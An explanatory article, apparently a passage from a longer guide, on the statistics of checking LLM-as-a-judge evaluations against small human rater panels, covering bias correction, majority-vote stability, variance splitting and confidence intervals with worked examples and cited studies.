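An unacceptable label counts as 1 and an acceptable one as 0. If people flag 25% of the labelled replies as unacceptable and the judge flags 20% of the same replies, the developer adds five percentage points to the judge's rate on the new replies.

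Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They prove that PPI gives the right answer on average, however bad the judge is, and that with large samples its estimates vary less from sample to sample than those from the correction based on sensitivity and specificity. Both results assume that the developer chose the labelled replies at random from the same source as the new ones.

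The constructed panel shows why that assumption matters. On the eleven replies with a majority label, the judge and the majority each flagged six, because the judge's one miss cancels its one false alarm. The average gap is therefore zero, and PPI leaves the new rate at 40% instead of lowering it to 32%. If only about a third of the new replies are bad, there are more good replies to flag by mistake and fewer bad ones to miss, so the errors no longer cancel.

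Lee and colleagues prefer the sensitivity and specificity formula for this reason. It allows the share of bad replies to differ between the two sets, as long as the judge catches bad replies and passes good ones at the same rates in both. But a developer who picks difficult replies for a pilot may break that assumption too, since the judge will probably make more errors on them than on everyday replies. The safest approach is to label a random sample of the replies for which the developer wants to know the rate of bad ones. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work applying PPI to AI evaluation assumes that earlier answers don't affect what people label next, so the developer should also decide how to choose the sample before seeing any labels.

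A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the judge counts:

estimated rate = human average on the labelled replies + λ × (judge's average on the new replies − judge's average on the labelled replies)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the simple form of PPI. The best value of λ is larger for a better judge. With that value, the estimate is at least as precise as one based on the human labels alone, which the simple form does not guarantee. But the developer has to estimate λ too, and a dozen labels are too few to do that well.

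Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, presents software that makes λ more stable when there are few human labels, but reports no statistics with fewer than 15 items or 15 human labels. Arawjo also suggests that a judge is worth using in this way if the square of its correlation with people is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The constructed panel's judge had a correlation of 0.76 with the raters' shares, which gives a square of 0.58, so it would be good enough to use, but the pilot would still be too small.

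### Comparing two chatbots

Developers often care more about whether one chatbot is safer than another than about either one's exact rate. Judges can be more lenient towards one chatbot's style than another's, so an uncorrected comparison could rank the two in the wrong order. The order would be right if the judge's errors were the same for both.

Arawjo warns researchers never to run significance tests directly on a judge's scores, even after a good check against human labels. In his simulations, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect", for many agreement measures on numerical scores. One likely reason is that a small, consistent bias is easier to mistake for a real difference when the judge has little random error. In one demonstration, a judge with "substantial" agreement produced a highly significant but false result, even though the hypothetical researchers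 had combined several judges, kept a separate validation set and used two human raters. The risk is lower, but still present, with Cohen's kappa on yes-or-no labels.

Correcting both chatbots' rates with one set of human labels can make the comparison worse. Suppose 20% of replies from each of two chatbots are unacceptable, but the second chatbot words its bad replies more politely. The judge catches 80% of the first chatbot's bad replies and 40% of the second's, and its specificity is 90% for both. It therefore flags 24% of the first chatbot's replies and 16% of the second's. If the developer corrected both rates using the sensitivity measured on the first chatbot, the results would be 20% and about 9%, and the false difference would grow from 8 points to about 11.

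Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) attributes the growth to the formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, which statisticians call Youden's J. Dividing by J magnifies any mismatch between the chatbots. In this example J is 0.7, so the 8-point difference becomes about 11.4 points. A J of 0.1 would multiply it by ten. If J were 0, the judge would flag good and bad replies equally often, and no correction would be possible.

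When Mistral Large judged two models' responses to biology questions with known answers, Fiedler found that its J was much lower for Gemma 3 (0.09) than for Qwen 2.5 (0.38). In the more severe of his two case studies, sharing one correction between models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. PPI++ with separate labels for each model performed better in his simulations. He recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, with intervals for both. This requires human labels for every chatbot, so it loses much of the labeling that a shared correction would save.

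### Lenient judges in a medical study

Current judges can be so lenient that the direction of their errors matters a great deal. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in medical conversations and collected replies from four chatbots. A reply was acceptable if it acknowledged that information was missing, expressed suitable uncertainty or asked a clarifying question. Afrasyab, a physician, and two independent clinicians labelled 50 replies without knowing the judges' verdicts or which chatbot had written each reply.

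The clinicians approved 52% and 70% of the replies, while the four judges approved between 66% and 84%. Afrasyab's published counts also give each judge's sensitivity and specificity against the majority of the three people, who called 46% of the replies unacceptable:

| Judge | Replies called unacceptable | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16% | 30% | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20% | 30% | 89% |
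| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% | 48% | 89% |
| Grok 4.3 | 34% | 57% | 85% |

GPT-5.5 missed 16 of the 23 replies that the majority rejected, and rejected only one that the majority accepted. A developer who used its raw figures would think the problem was about a third as common as these raters found it. Those figures would be difficult to correct because the model's J is only 0.27, so a one-point error in the flagged rate becomes an error of nearly four points in the corrected rate.

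Adding more judges doesn't remove an error they share. All four judges approved 31 of the replies, but the stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of those.

The study also gives a realistic example of a judge whose leniency may depend on the chatbot. When GPT-5.5 judged its own replies, it found 14% unacceptable, which made it look like the second-best chatbot. The other three judges found an average of 30% of the same replies unacceptable, close to the worst result. Some of this gap arose because GPT-5.5 was lenient towards every chatbot. After Afrasyab allowed for that, GPT-5.5's remaining preference for its own replies wasn't statistically significant by itself, although judges across the panel tended to favour chatbots from their own provider.

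The evidence that the judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician is fairly convincing, since all four erred in the same direction and the finding doesn't depend on Afrasyab's labels. The exact percentages are much less reliable. The 50 replies answered only 33 different prompts. Many of these prompts were cut off mid-word, and Afrasyab judged that 14 could still be answered. He was also the study's only author, one of its three raters and the founder of the company that funded it.

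### When a judge is too generous and too harsh

A language-model judge can rate some cases too high and others too low. In a study led by Matthew Grizzard, 940 people rated 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations, and two ChatGPT models predicted their average ratings. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), the predictions correlated highly with the ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral actions as better than people did, and bad actions as worse.

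Adding the same amount to every prediction wouldn't fix this. If the models rated good actions one point too high and bad actions one point too low, the average gap across equal numbers of each would be zero, although every prediction was wrong. PPI could estimate the average rating of similar situations, but it wouldn't correct the individual predictions. Rescaling also couldn't restore distinctions that the models never made. One model used only nine different scores for the 60 situations and the other used 16, while people's average ratings took 57 values. Both models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, are old, so the size of the gaps may not apply to current judges.

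Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, offer a more flexible correction. They assume that people's ratings reflect an underlying score, and that the judge's score is a stretched or compressed version of it, shifted according to features such as the reply's length. The developer can estimate these effects from a small set of human ratings and then reverse them. The corrected scores of six judges matched human ratings better than the raw scores did on two benchmarks.

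This method also predicts how likely people are to choose each rating, which is useful for replies they disagree about. But it moves the judge's ratings towards people's ratings, whether or not the people are right. If raters prefer long replies for no good reason, a well-corrected judge will rate those replies higher too.

### When there is no true label

The main objection to correcting a judge on ambiguous replies is that measuring its sensitivity and specificity requires true labels. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or that a rule chosen in advance has settled their disagreements. They concede that where people systematically disagree, the target may have to be a distribution of human judgments.

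In the medical study, the corrected rate can change substantially depending on which clinician's labels are used. Grok 4.3 was more lenient than one clinician and slightly stricter than the other. Suppose it flagged 25% of a large set of new replies. The corrected rate would be 32% using its sensitivity and specificity against the stricter clinician, and 11% using those against the more lenient one. Afrasyab suggests that both clinicians may have had a defensible policy, one asking for clarification before giving advice and the other giving conditional advice while admitting uncertainty. If so, more labels would make each estimate more precise but would not make the two estimates agree.

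Using the majority label doesn't entirely avoid the problem. The 32% estimate for the constructed panel left out reply 7, on which the raters tied. Counting it as unacceptable lowers the estimate to 30%, and counting it as acceptable lowers it to 13%.

The best answer to the objection is to correct the judge towards the share of raters who object, which the developer can define without a true label. PPI works with shares as well as with yes-or-no labels. Across all twelve replies, the raters objected 54.2% of the time and the judge 58.3%, so a flagged rate of 40% is corrected to about 36%. If the twelve replies resemble the new ones, this estimates how often a randomly chosen rater would object to a new reply. The estimate includes the tied reply and doesn't require anyone to decide which raters were right. Rating indeterminacy still affects it, because the shares depend on how undecided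 raters chose when they had to pick one label.

An average objection rate of 36% could mean that every rater objects to the same third or so of the replies, or that about a third of the raters object to each reply. To tell these apart, the developer can define an unacceptable reply as one that at least two thirds of the raters object to. By that definition, the judge flagged all five unacceptable replies and accepted five of the other seven. The corrected rate is 16%. This definition is clear even when raters disagree, although with twelve different raters, different replies might have reached the two-thirds threshold.

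## How firm the majority of ten to fifteen raters is

If a developer recruited another twelve people in the same way and gave them the same instructions, some of the majority labels would change. Oesterling and colleagues estimate that 3,000 to 6,000 labels in BeaverTails, a collection of chatbot replies labelled for safety, could change with different raters. Their figure is a rough guess extrapolated from how often pairs of language models disagreed. A developer who has kept the votes can work out how likely each reply's majority label is to change.

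### From twelve votes to a wider population

Suppose the raters are a random sample from a large population, some share of whom would object to a given reply. Before seeing any votes, the developer treats every share from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After a vote of seven to five, a share near 58% is the most likely, but the population could still lean the other way. The probability that it leans the same way as the panel equals the probability of getting at most seven heads in 13 tosses of a fair coin:

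(1 + 13 + 78 + 286 + 715 + 1,287 + 1,716 + 1,716) / 8,192 = 71%

The numbers in brackets are how many of the 8,192 possible sequences have no heads, one head and so on up to seven. For a vote of eight to four, the developer includes the numbers for up to eight heads, and for nine to three, up to nine.

The same assumptions also predict how a second panel of twelve would vote:

| First panel's vote | Population leans the same way | Second panel has the same majority | Second panel ties | Second panel has the opposite majority |
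|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 5 | 71% | 57% | 15% | 28% |
| 8 to 4 | 87% | 72% | 12% | 16% |
| 9 to 3 | 95% | 84% | 8% | 8% |
| 10 to 2 | 99% | 92% | 4% | 3% |

A second panel is also a small sample, so it is less likely than the population to agree with the first. On average, it would repeat about nine of the eleven majority labels in the constructed panel, reverse about one and tie on about one.

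The judge disagreed with the panel's majority on replies 6 and 8, where the votes were seven to five. For each, there is a 29% chance that most of the population would agree with the judge, so either miss may not be an error. Some of the judge's nine matches may be errors for the same reason. On average, the judge would match the population's majority on 9.2 of the eleven replies, close to the nine it matched with the panel. The small panel therefore leaves more doubt about which replies the judge got wrong than about how many.

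These percentages are probably too high for replies the developer chose for their ambiguity. If the developer accounts for an expected even split by adding four imaginary votes to each side, the 71% falls to 67%, and the 95% for a nine-to-three vote falls to 91%.

Some researchers check stability by deleting votes. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), a study of whether people think a picture supports a sentence, collected five votes on each of 225 items and found that its results held when one vote was removed. This is a weak test. Deleting any one rater from the constructed panel would leave all eleven majority labels unchanged, because a vote of seven to five becomes six to five at worst. But a new panel would reverse a seven-to-five vote more than a quarter of the time. With an odd number of raters, one vote can decide a label, and *STABLEVAL* (2026) shows that dropping raters at random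 can then change how AI systems rank when their scores are close.

The number of raters needed for a firm majority depends on how divided the population is. If 75% of people would object to a reply, the majority of a nine-person panel will match the population's about 95% of the time. If only 58% would object, the panel needs about 95 people to be as accurate. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023) found a similar range by a different method, estimating that 6 to 14 raters would give reliable labels on six of its nine datasets and that two others would need 85 to 95.

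### Strict raters and raters who waver

The constructed panel's counts don't show whether the raters differ only in strictness or are equally strict but hold different, settled views. The raters might also waver, each objecting to a reply at random with a probability equal to the share of the panel that objected (7/12 for reply 6, for example).

Three further pieces of information help to tell these possibilities apart:

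| | Differ only in strictness | Equally strict, with settled views | Waver at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that each rater rejects | 1 to 12 | 6 or 7 | mostly 5 to 8 |
| Labels kept when rating again | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | about 8 of 12 |
| Variance due to replies | 31% | 28% | 29% |
| Variance due to raters | 31% | 0% | 0% |
| Residual variance | 38% | 72% | 71% |

**Rejection rates** require no extra data if the developer recorded who cast each vote. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a study of a chatbot that answers students' questions about deferrals, the three raters' average correctness scores were 1.14, 1.28 and 1.30 on a scale from 0 to 2, so one was slightly stricter than the others. Omar and colleagues point out that many existing datasets omit raters' identities, which makes this check impossible.

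Having raters label the same item twice shows how settled their judgments are. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical device in research papers, two annotators unknowingly labelled 80 items twice. One kept the same label on 61 items and the other on 67. A rater's strictness can also change over time. The second annotator called 5.6% of one group of items "annoying" in the first batch and 10.0% in a batch labelled on a different day. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023) had 19 people rate the safety of conversations in two phases and found that they sometimes contradicted themselves. It warns that even a unanimous label may be unreliable when few people rated the item.

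**Splitting the variance** puts a size on each source of disagreement. The developer codes an objection as 1 and an acceptance as 0, then treats each label as a sum:

label = overall rate + effect of the reply + effect of the rater + residual

A standard analysis of variance gives a mean square for each part, which measures how much that part makes the labels vary. For the panel that differs only in strictness, the mean squares are 1.083 for replies, 1.083 for raters and 0.098 for the residual. Each reply has twelve votes, so the variance due to replies is (1.083 − 0.098) / 12, or 0.082. The same calculation gives 0.082 for raters, because each rater labelled twelve replies. Adding the residual brings the total variance to 0.263, and replies and raters each account for 31% of it.

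The residual is 38% even when nobody wavers, so it doesn't measure carelessness. It is this high because, with yes-or-no labels, a difference in strictness affects only the replies on which one rater objects and the other doesn't. The residual is also almost the same whether raters hold settled views or waver at random, so the developer still needs repeat ratings to tell the two apart.

Published figures often combine strictness and the residual. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, the study of mental-health chatbots described earlier, found that about 27% of the variance in three experts' ratings came from real differences between the responses, and the other 73% from disagreement and measurement error together. If much of that 73% came from the experts' different clinical frameworks, as the researchers argue, telling them to rate more carefully would not remove that part.

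### What more raters would add

The share of raters who object becomes more reliable as the panel grows, even if individual raters agree poorly. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, demonstrated this by twice collecting 13 ratings of how similar the words were in each of 353 pairs. Single ratings from the two rounds agreed at 0.574 on Krippendorff's alpha, while averages of 13 agreed at 0.940. An old formula, named after Spearman and Brown, predicts this kind of improvement:

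reliability of the average of *k* ratings = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *r* is the reliability of a single rating. Using the constructed panel's alpha of 0.28 for *r* gives a reliability of about 0.82 for the average of twelve votes. Raters whose agreement is only "fair" can thus produce a reasonably reliable ranking of replies by the share who object. But the formula applies to averages, and Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent for majority votes on yes-or-no labels. A reliable average also doesn't make a seven-to-five majority firm, because the vote is still close to the 50% line.

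The benefit of recruiting more raters depends on why the raters disagree. If they waver at random, each new vote helps average out the noise, but asking the existing raters again would help just as much. If they have settled views, they will give the same answers when asked again, so the developer needs new raters to learn how common those views are.

If raters differ in strictness, new people are again more useful than repeat ratings, but an unusually strict panel shifts the votes on all the borderline replies at once. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of ignoring which labels come from the same rater. They simulated comparisons between a model that matched the human raters and one with 30% of its responses altered at random. With 5,000 labels drawn from DICES, the p-value for a difference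 in accuracy was 0.019 when they ignored which rater gave each label and 0.045 when they accounted for it. In a collection of comments rated for toxicity, the same people rated batches of 20, and accounting for the batches raised the number of labels needed from 500 to 2,500. Treating every label as independent can make a result look much firmer than it is, however the developer divides the budget between raters and replies.

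The judge's two misses were accepting reply 6 and rejecting reply 8. If raters differ only in strictness, everyone who objects to reply 8 also objects to reply 6, so a majority that rejects reply 8 must also reject reply 6. A new panel of such raters might agree with the judge on one of the two replies, but not on both.

If raters differ greatly in strictness, they may have interpreted the criterion differently. Before recruiting anyone, a developer could try stating more precisely how serious a problem must be to make a reply unacceptable.

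### When twelve votes are worth fewer than twelve

The percentages for a wider population assume, as Condorcet's argument does, that raters decide independently. If they discuss the replies or share a background that affects their judgement, they may all depart from the population's view in the same direction. Twelve votes then contain less information:

effective number of votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

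Here *n* is the number of raters and *ρ* is the correlation between any two raters' deviations from the population's view of a reply. If *ρ* is 0.1, twelve raters are equivalent to 12 / 2.1, or about 5.7, independent ones. At that correlation, even a thousand raters from the same source would be equivalent to fewer than ten independent ones. If the developer roughly corrects for this by scaling down the votes in proportion, the probability that the population agrees with the panel falls from 71% to about 64% for a vote of seven to five, and from 99% to about 93% for ten to two.

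These values of *ρ* are illustrative. A developer can't estimate the correlation from one panel's votes on a reply, because a bias that the whole panel shares looks the same as a view that the whole population holds. Comparing panels recruited from different places would help.

Discussion is the easiest source of dependence to avoid. If one confident rater persuades four others, the panel records five votes for one person's opinion. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) describes a project in which annotators resolved disagreements through several rounds of discussion and revised their guidelines. When a new annotator joined in the third round, exact agreement fell to 39%, and the newcomer's chance-corrected agreement with the two returning annotators was only 0.08 and 0.11. The newcomer may have misunderstood the task, or the returning annotators may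 have developed a shared reading of the guidelines that couldn't be learned from the written text. The samples were small, and the results don't distinguish between these explanations.

If the developer collects everyone's labels before any discussion, the raters can still benefit from discussing the replies, and their independent votes are preserved. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) did this when five of its authors rated the difficulty of test questions. Three of them rated each question separately before the group met to reach a consensus. The separate ratings made it possible to measure agreement before the meeting, but coauthors probably share assumptions that outsiders don't.

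It is harder to know which shared backgrounds matter. Movva and colleagues measured how closely each DICES rater's labels correlated with GPT-4's. The correlations often varied as much among people of the same race and gender as across the whole panel. They varied more among Asian men than among all raters, but less among Latinx women. A panel balanced by race and gender may therefore still lack variety in other ways, such as professional training or experience of online abuse. However, these correlations measure agreement with a model, not how independent the raters were of one another.

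### The best attainable score on divisive questions

When a panel's majority labels are uncertain, even a judge that knew the population's opinion perfectly would disagree with some of them. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) introduces BEST (Bayesian Estimated Score Terminus), a method for estimating the score such a judge would get.

Their data came from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers reply with one of five verdicts, such as that the poster was wrong, someone else was, or nobody was. The researchers collected about 627,000 verdicts on 32,766 anecdotes, with a median of eight per anecdote, so they had the same problem of small panels.

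BEST assumes that a certain share of the community would give each verdict on an anecdote, and that the recorded verdicts are a random sample. The estimate takes four steps:

1. Fit a prior to all the anecdotes together, which describes how common clear and divisive cases are.
2. Combine this prior with the votes on each anecdote to find which shares are plausible for it.
3. Draw one plausible set of shares for each anecdote, and score a judge that knows those shares against the recorded votes.
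4. Repeat the draw thousands of times and average the scores.

In simulations where the researchers knew the true answer, the accuracy estimate was off by no more than about 1%, even with three votes per item. On the real anecdotes, they used macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that averages how well a judge identifies each of the five verdicts. BEST was 0.707, human performance was 0.490, and the best model they tested, now very old, scored 0.305. The researchers consider the human score misleading on divisive questions, so a developer who aimed only to match it would have set the target too low.

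For two labels and a uniform prior, BEST can be calculated directly from the probabilities for a wider population. A judge that always chose the label favored by most of the population would match the constructed panel's majority 71% of the time when the vote was seven to five, 87% when it was eight to four, and more often for wider margins. Across the eleven replies, it would match about ten on average, or 91%. The actual judge matched nine, about as many as a second human panel would. It therefore fell about one reply short of BEST, although on a sample this small any judge could beat BEST by luck.

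Like the panel, the method assumes that people vote independently, but forum users could read earlier comments before giving a verdict. Lourie and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only direct replies to the original post, and the comments appeared below the response form. If earlier comments still influenced later ones, the votes would be more one-sided than people's private opinions, and the estimated ceiling would be too high.

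### What a single rater leaves unknown

Under the uniform prior, a single vote agrees with most of the population 75% of the time, slightly more often than the majority in a vote of seven to five. This is because a single vote might concern a reply that almost everyone sees the same way, while a seven-to-five vote shows that the reply is divisive. One rater's labels can be right fairly often, but you can't tell from them which ones are doubtful. *In the Eye of the Beholder* compared single labels from an older dataset with the majority of five new votes. Of the items originally labelled as a match between picture and sentence, 23% got a new majority for "neutral".

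Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, used one rater to check a judge, Llama-3.1-8B, that had classified more than two million chatbot responses. The judge put each response into one of six categories, including complying, refusing, asking for clarification and offering "safe help", which means limited assistance or a harmless alternative. After practising on 30 responses, the rater labelled 105 others and agreed with the judge's final labels on 72 (68.6%), with a Cohen's kappa of 0.56.

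Most of the disagreement concerned one category:

| Rater's label | Responses | Judge agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 38 | 35 |
| Refusal | 21 | 18 |
| Clarification | 15 | 14 |
| Safe help | 27 | 5 |
| Treating outside text as data | 4 | 0 |

The judge labeled 15 of the 22 disputed safe-help responses as compliance. Gupta and Tanwisuth reviewed the disputed cases with help from an AI system and found that the judge had overlooked the limits in some of those responses, while the rater had applied "safe help" too broadly to others. Five of the 15 declined part of the request and offered an alternative, as the definition requires, but seven gave information without any visible refusal or limit. The rater also seems to have misapplied the last category in all four cases. The review wasn't an independent human rating, and the researchers left the original labels unchanged.

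A second rater would have made the result much easier to interpret. If that person had also chosen "safe help" for most of the disputed responses, the judge would probably be wrong. If the two people had often disagreed, the definition would need rewriting, and 68.6% might be close to what another person would score. The second rater would also need to rate some undisputed responses, without knowing which were which, to show how often people agree on those.

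Given this limit, Gupta and Tanwisuth describe the 68.6% as agreement with one rater rather than as the judge's accuracy, and they don't use the judge's agreement with itself as a substitute. Three versions of the judge's prompt agreed with one another at an average kappa of 0.75, but they used the same model and could share its mistakes. Checking the judge against one rater still helps identify the category that needs work. It gives a developer good reason to distrust the judge's counts of safe help, but doesn't establish whether the true number is higher or lower.

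## What ten to fifteen replies can show

The judge's 82% agreement comes from only eleven replies, and another eleven from the same chatbot would probably give a different score, even if every majority label were certain. The developer wants to know the judge's true rate of agreement, which is the share of majority labels it would match if people labelled every reply the chatbot might give. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that should include the true rate in about 95% of samples. The methods below assume that the developer drew the replies at random.

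### Nine matches out of eleven

Most textbooks give this formula, which relies on the bell-shaped normal curve:

observed rate ± 1.96 × √(observed rate × (1 − observed rate) / number of replies)

For nine matches in eleven, the textbook interval is 82% plus or minus 23 points, or 59% to 105%. The upper limit is impossible because the formula adds and subtracts the same amount, and 82% is only 18 points below 100%. The formula also estimates the error from the score itself, so if the judge had matched all eleven replies, the estimated error would be zero and the interval would run from 100% to 100%. A judge with a true rate of 90% will match all eleven 31% of the time, which is the main reason the textbook interval would contain its true rate in only 68% of samples.

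The **exact interval**, which Clopper and Pearson introduced in 1934, uses the probability of each possible count instead of an approximating curve. Its lower limit is 48%, because a judge with that true rate would match nine or more replies only 2.5% of the time. Its upper limit is 98%, the true rate at which a judge would match nine or fewer 2.5% of the time.

**Wilson's interval** keeps the normal curve but calculates the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) separately for each possible true rate. It includes every true rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed 82%. If the true rate were 52%, the standard error would be 15 points, and 82% would be about 1.96 standard errors above it. If the true rate were 95%, the standard error would be 6.7 points, and 82% would be about 1.96 standard errors below it. The interval is therefore 52% to 95%.

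| Method | 9 of 11 matches | 12 of 12 matches |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook normal | 59% to 105% | 100% to 100% |
| Exact | 48% to 98% | 74% to 100% |
| Wilson | 52% to 95% | 76% to 100% |
| Bayesian, with a uniform prior | 52% to 95% | 75% to 100% |
| Bootstrap | 55% to 100% | 100% to 100% |

Even a perfect score on twelve replies is compatible with a judge that is wrong about one reply in four.

A judge that tossed a coin would match the majority on nine or more of the eleven replies 67 times in 2,048, or 3.3% of the time. If nine or more misses would have surprised the developer just as much, the figure doubles to 6.5%. The exact interval includes 50% and Wilson's just excludes it, so whether the judge "beats chance" depends on the method, which the developer should choose before seeing the score. Chance is also a very low standard. The average rater matched the majority of the other raters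 77% of the time when the tied reply was left out, and 77% is well inside all five intervals for nine matches in eleven.

Correcting for chance makes the result harder to interpret. The judge's Cohen's kappa was 0.63. Dividing the textbook standard error by 1 minus the expected agreement gives an interval from 0.17 to 1.09, although kappa can't exceed 1. Putting Wilson's limits through the kappa formula, with expected agreement held at 50.4%, gives a more sensible interval from 0.04 to 0.90. That range runs from almost no agreement beyond chance to "almost perfect" agreement on the Landis and Koch scale, so eleven replies are far too few to support calling this judge's agreement "substantial".

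Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these methods on simulated evaluations. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the textbook formula for large samples.) They drew 100 true success rates, generated 200 datasets for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often each method's interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. Wilson's interval and the Bayesian one came close to their stated level at every size. The exact interval guarantees at least its stated level but tends to be wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues therefore recommend Wilson's or the Bayesian interval, which take no more effort to calculate. They deliberately name no sample size above which the textbook formula is safe.

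### What a bootstrap can do with a dozen replies

A bootstrap avoids formulas by treating the sample as if it were all the replies the chatbot might give. The software draws eleven replies from the original eleven, allowing repeats, and calculates their score. It repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of those scores is the percentile interval, here 55% to 100%.

A bootstrap can give an interval for Krippendorff's alpha and other measures with no simple formula for their uncertainty, but it can only resample the replies it has. If the judge always fails when a user mentions a child, and no user in the sample does, no repetition will contain that failure. A judge that matched the human majority on every reply in the sample will also match it in every repetition, so the interval will have no width. Bowyer and colleagues saw this happen with real models on a set of 15 competition mathematics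 problems.

Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, advocates the method but warns that in small samples the percentile interval contains the true value much too rarely. He also rejects the old rule that 30 observations are enough for ordinary t-intervals and suggests thinking of 5,000 instead. With a dozen replies, a developer can still use the bootstrap to see how much a score depends on one or two of them. The bootstrap interval should be read as a minimum, since the real uncertainty is probably larger.

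### Comparing two judges on the same replies

Developers often try two judges, or two prompts for one judge, on the same replies. The exact paired test, a version of McNemar's test, compares them using only the replies where one judge matches the majority and the other doesn't. Separate intervals for each judge are a poor way to compare them, because both judges are likely to miss the majority on the same hard replies.

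If the judges are equally good, each such reply is equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. Suppose they differ on five replies and all five favour the first judge. The probability of that is (1/2)⁵, or 1/32. The second judge could have been the lucky one instead, so the developer doubles it:

p = 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625

With six differing replies, all favouring the same judge, p is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 0.031. Getting p below the customary threshold of 0.05 takes at least six differing replies if they all favour the same judge, and at least nine if one favours the other judge.

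On the constructed panel, this test can't show that any judge is better than the original one. Even a perfect judge would beat it only on replies 6 and 8, which gives a p-value of 0.5. The test also can't show that the original judge is better than one that calls every reply unacceptable without reading it. Only the original judge is right on replies 9 to 12, and only the other is right on reply 6. That four-to-one split gives a p-value of 0.375.

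Even 50 replies may be too few to rank judges. Afrasyab compared four judges on 50 medical replies and found that the intervals for their kappas overlapped heavily, so he describes their order as a pattern in the estimates, not an established ranking. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two judges are equally good, since a paired comparison can sometimes still find a difference. For small samples, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian paired comparison, which also gives the probability that one model is better than the other.

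### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "as good as a person"

A small study will usually find no significant difference between a judge and a human rater, even when the true difference is large. Suppose a rater matches the correct label 80% of the time, a judge matches it 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. With twelve replies, the exact paired test would miss this 20-point gap about 94% of the time. A developer who took "no significant difference" as proof that the judge could replace the rater would approve nearly every judge this bad, and using fewer replies would make that mistake even more likely.

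Showing that a judge is good enough requires a non-inferiority test with a margin fixed beforehand, as in the alternative annotator test. If the margin is ten points and the interval for the difference runs from 25 points worse to 30 points better, the study has shown neither that the judge is worse nor that it is acceptable.

Published checks sometimes don't test the gap between judge and human agreement against a stated margin. *EUDAIMONIA* reports a kappa of 0.71 for its judge and gives the human baseline for comparison in an appendix. Pairs of annotators labelled the same 90 replies, in three groups of 30, and agreed 88.9% of the time, for a kappa of 0.76. The paper concludes that the judge is about as consistent with people as they are with one another, because the two kappas are within 0.05. However, the annotators' kappa has a rough 95% interval of 0.62 to 0.90, so the true gap could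 be several times larger than the observed one, in either direction. The result is encouraging, but the paper doesn't state a margin or test the gap against one.

*Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), a benchmark of whether chatbots hold their position when users attack it, has a smaller human baseline. People labelled 152 items, but only 30 of those were labelled by two people. Their kappa with each other was 0.395, and with the judge it was between 0.405 and 0.469. Because these values are similar, the paper infers that most errors come from ambiguity near the boundary between labels rather than a systematic fault in the judge. That may well be right, since most disagreements were between adjacent labels. But if the two main labels were about equally common, a human kappa of 0.395 on 30 items has an interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.72. A judge could be much better or much worse than a second person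 and still produce these figures.

### Why 144 labels aren't 144 observations

Twelve raters each labeled twelve replies, and the judge agreed with 104 of the 144 labels, or 72.2%. These labels aren't independent, because all twelve labels on a reply are compared with the same decision by the judge, and each rater's strictness affects twelve labels. The standard error would be 3.7 percentage points only if the labels were independent.

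The right calculation adds up three parts:

variance of the average = reply variance / number of replies + rater variance / number of raters + residual variance / (number of replies × number of raters)

To apply this to the judge's agreement, the developer codes each comparison as 1 if the judge and rater agree and 0 if they don't, then splits the variance as before. If the raters differ only in strictness, the variance is 0.0233 for replies, 0.0006 for raters and 0.180 for the residual:

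0.0233/12 + 0.0006/12 + 0.180/144 = 0.0032

The standard error is the square root of that, 5.7 points. Recruiting more raters would reduce the second and third parts but not the first. Even with unlimited raters, the standard error would be 4.4 points, larger than the 3.7 the developer would calculate by wrongly treating the labels as independent.

Three raters labelling 48 replies would also produce 144 labels. The standard error for the judge's agreement would then be 4.4 points, as low as it would be with unlimited raters on the original twelve replies. Rater variance is tiny here because this judge is about as strict as the average rater, so strict and lenient raters agree with it at similar rates. Using only three raters would be riskier for a very lenient judge, whose score would depend heavily on which raters were chosen.

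They would also be a bad choice for estimating how often people object to the chatbot's replies, since one strict rater in three can raise the estimate a great deal. In the version of the panel where raters differ only in strictness, the standard errors are:

| Quantity | 12 replies, 12 raters | 48 replies, 3 raters | 48 replies, 12 raters, 3 per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's agreement with raters | 5.7 points | 4.4 points | 4.2 points |
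| Share of labels that are objections | 12.0 points | 17.2 points | 9.6 points |
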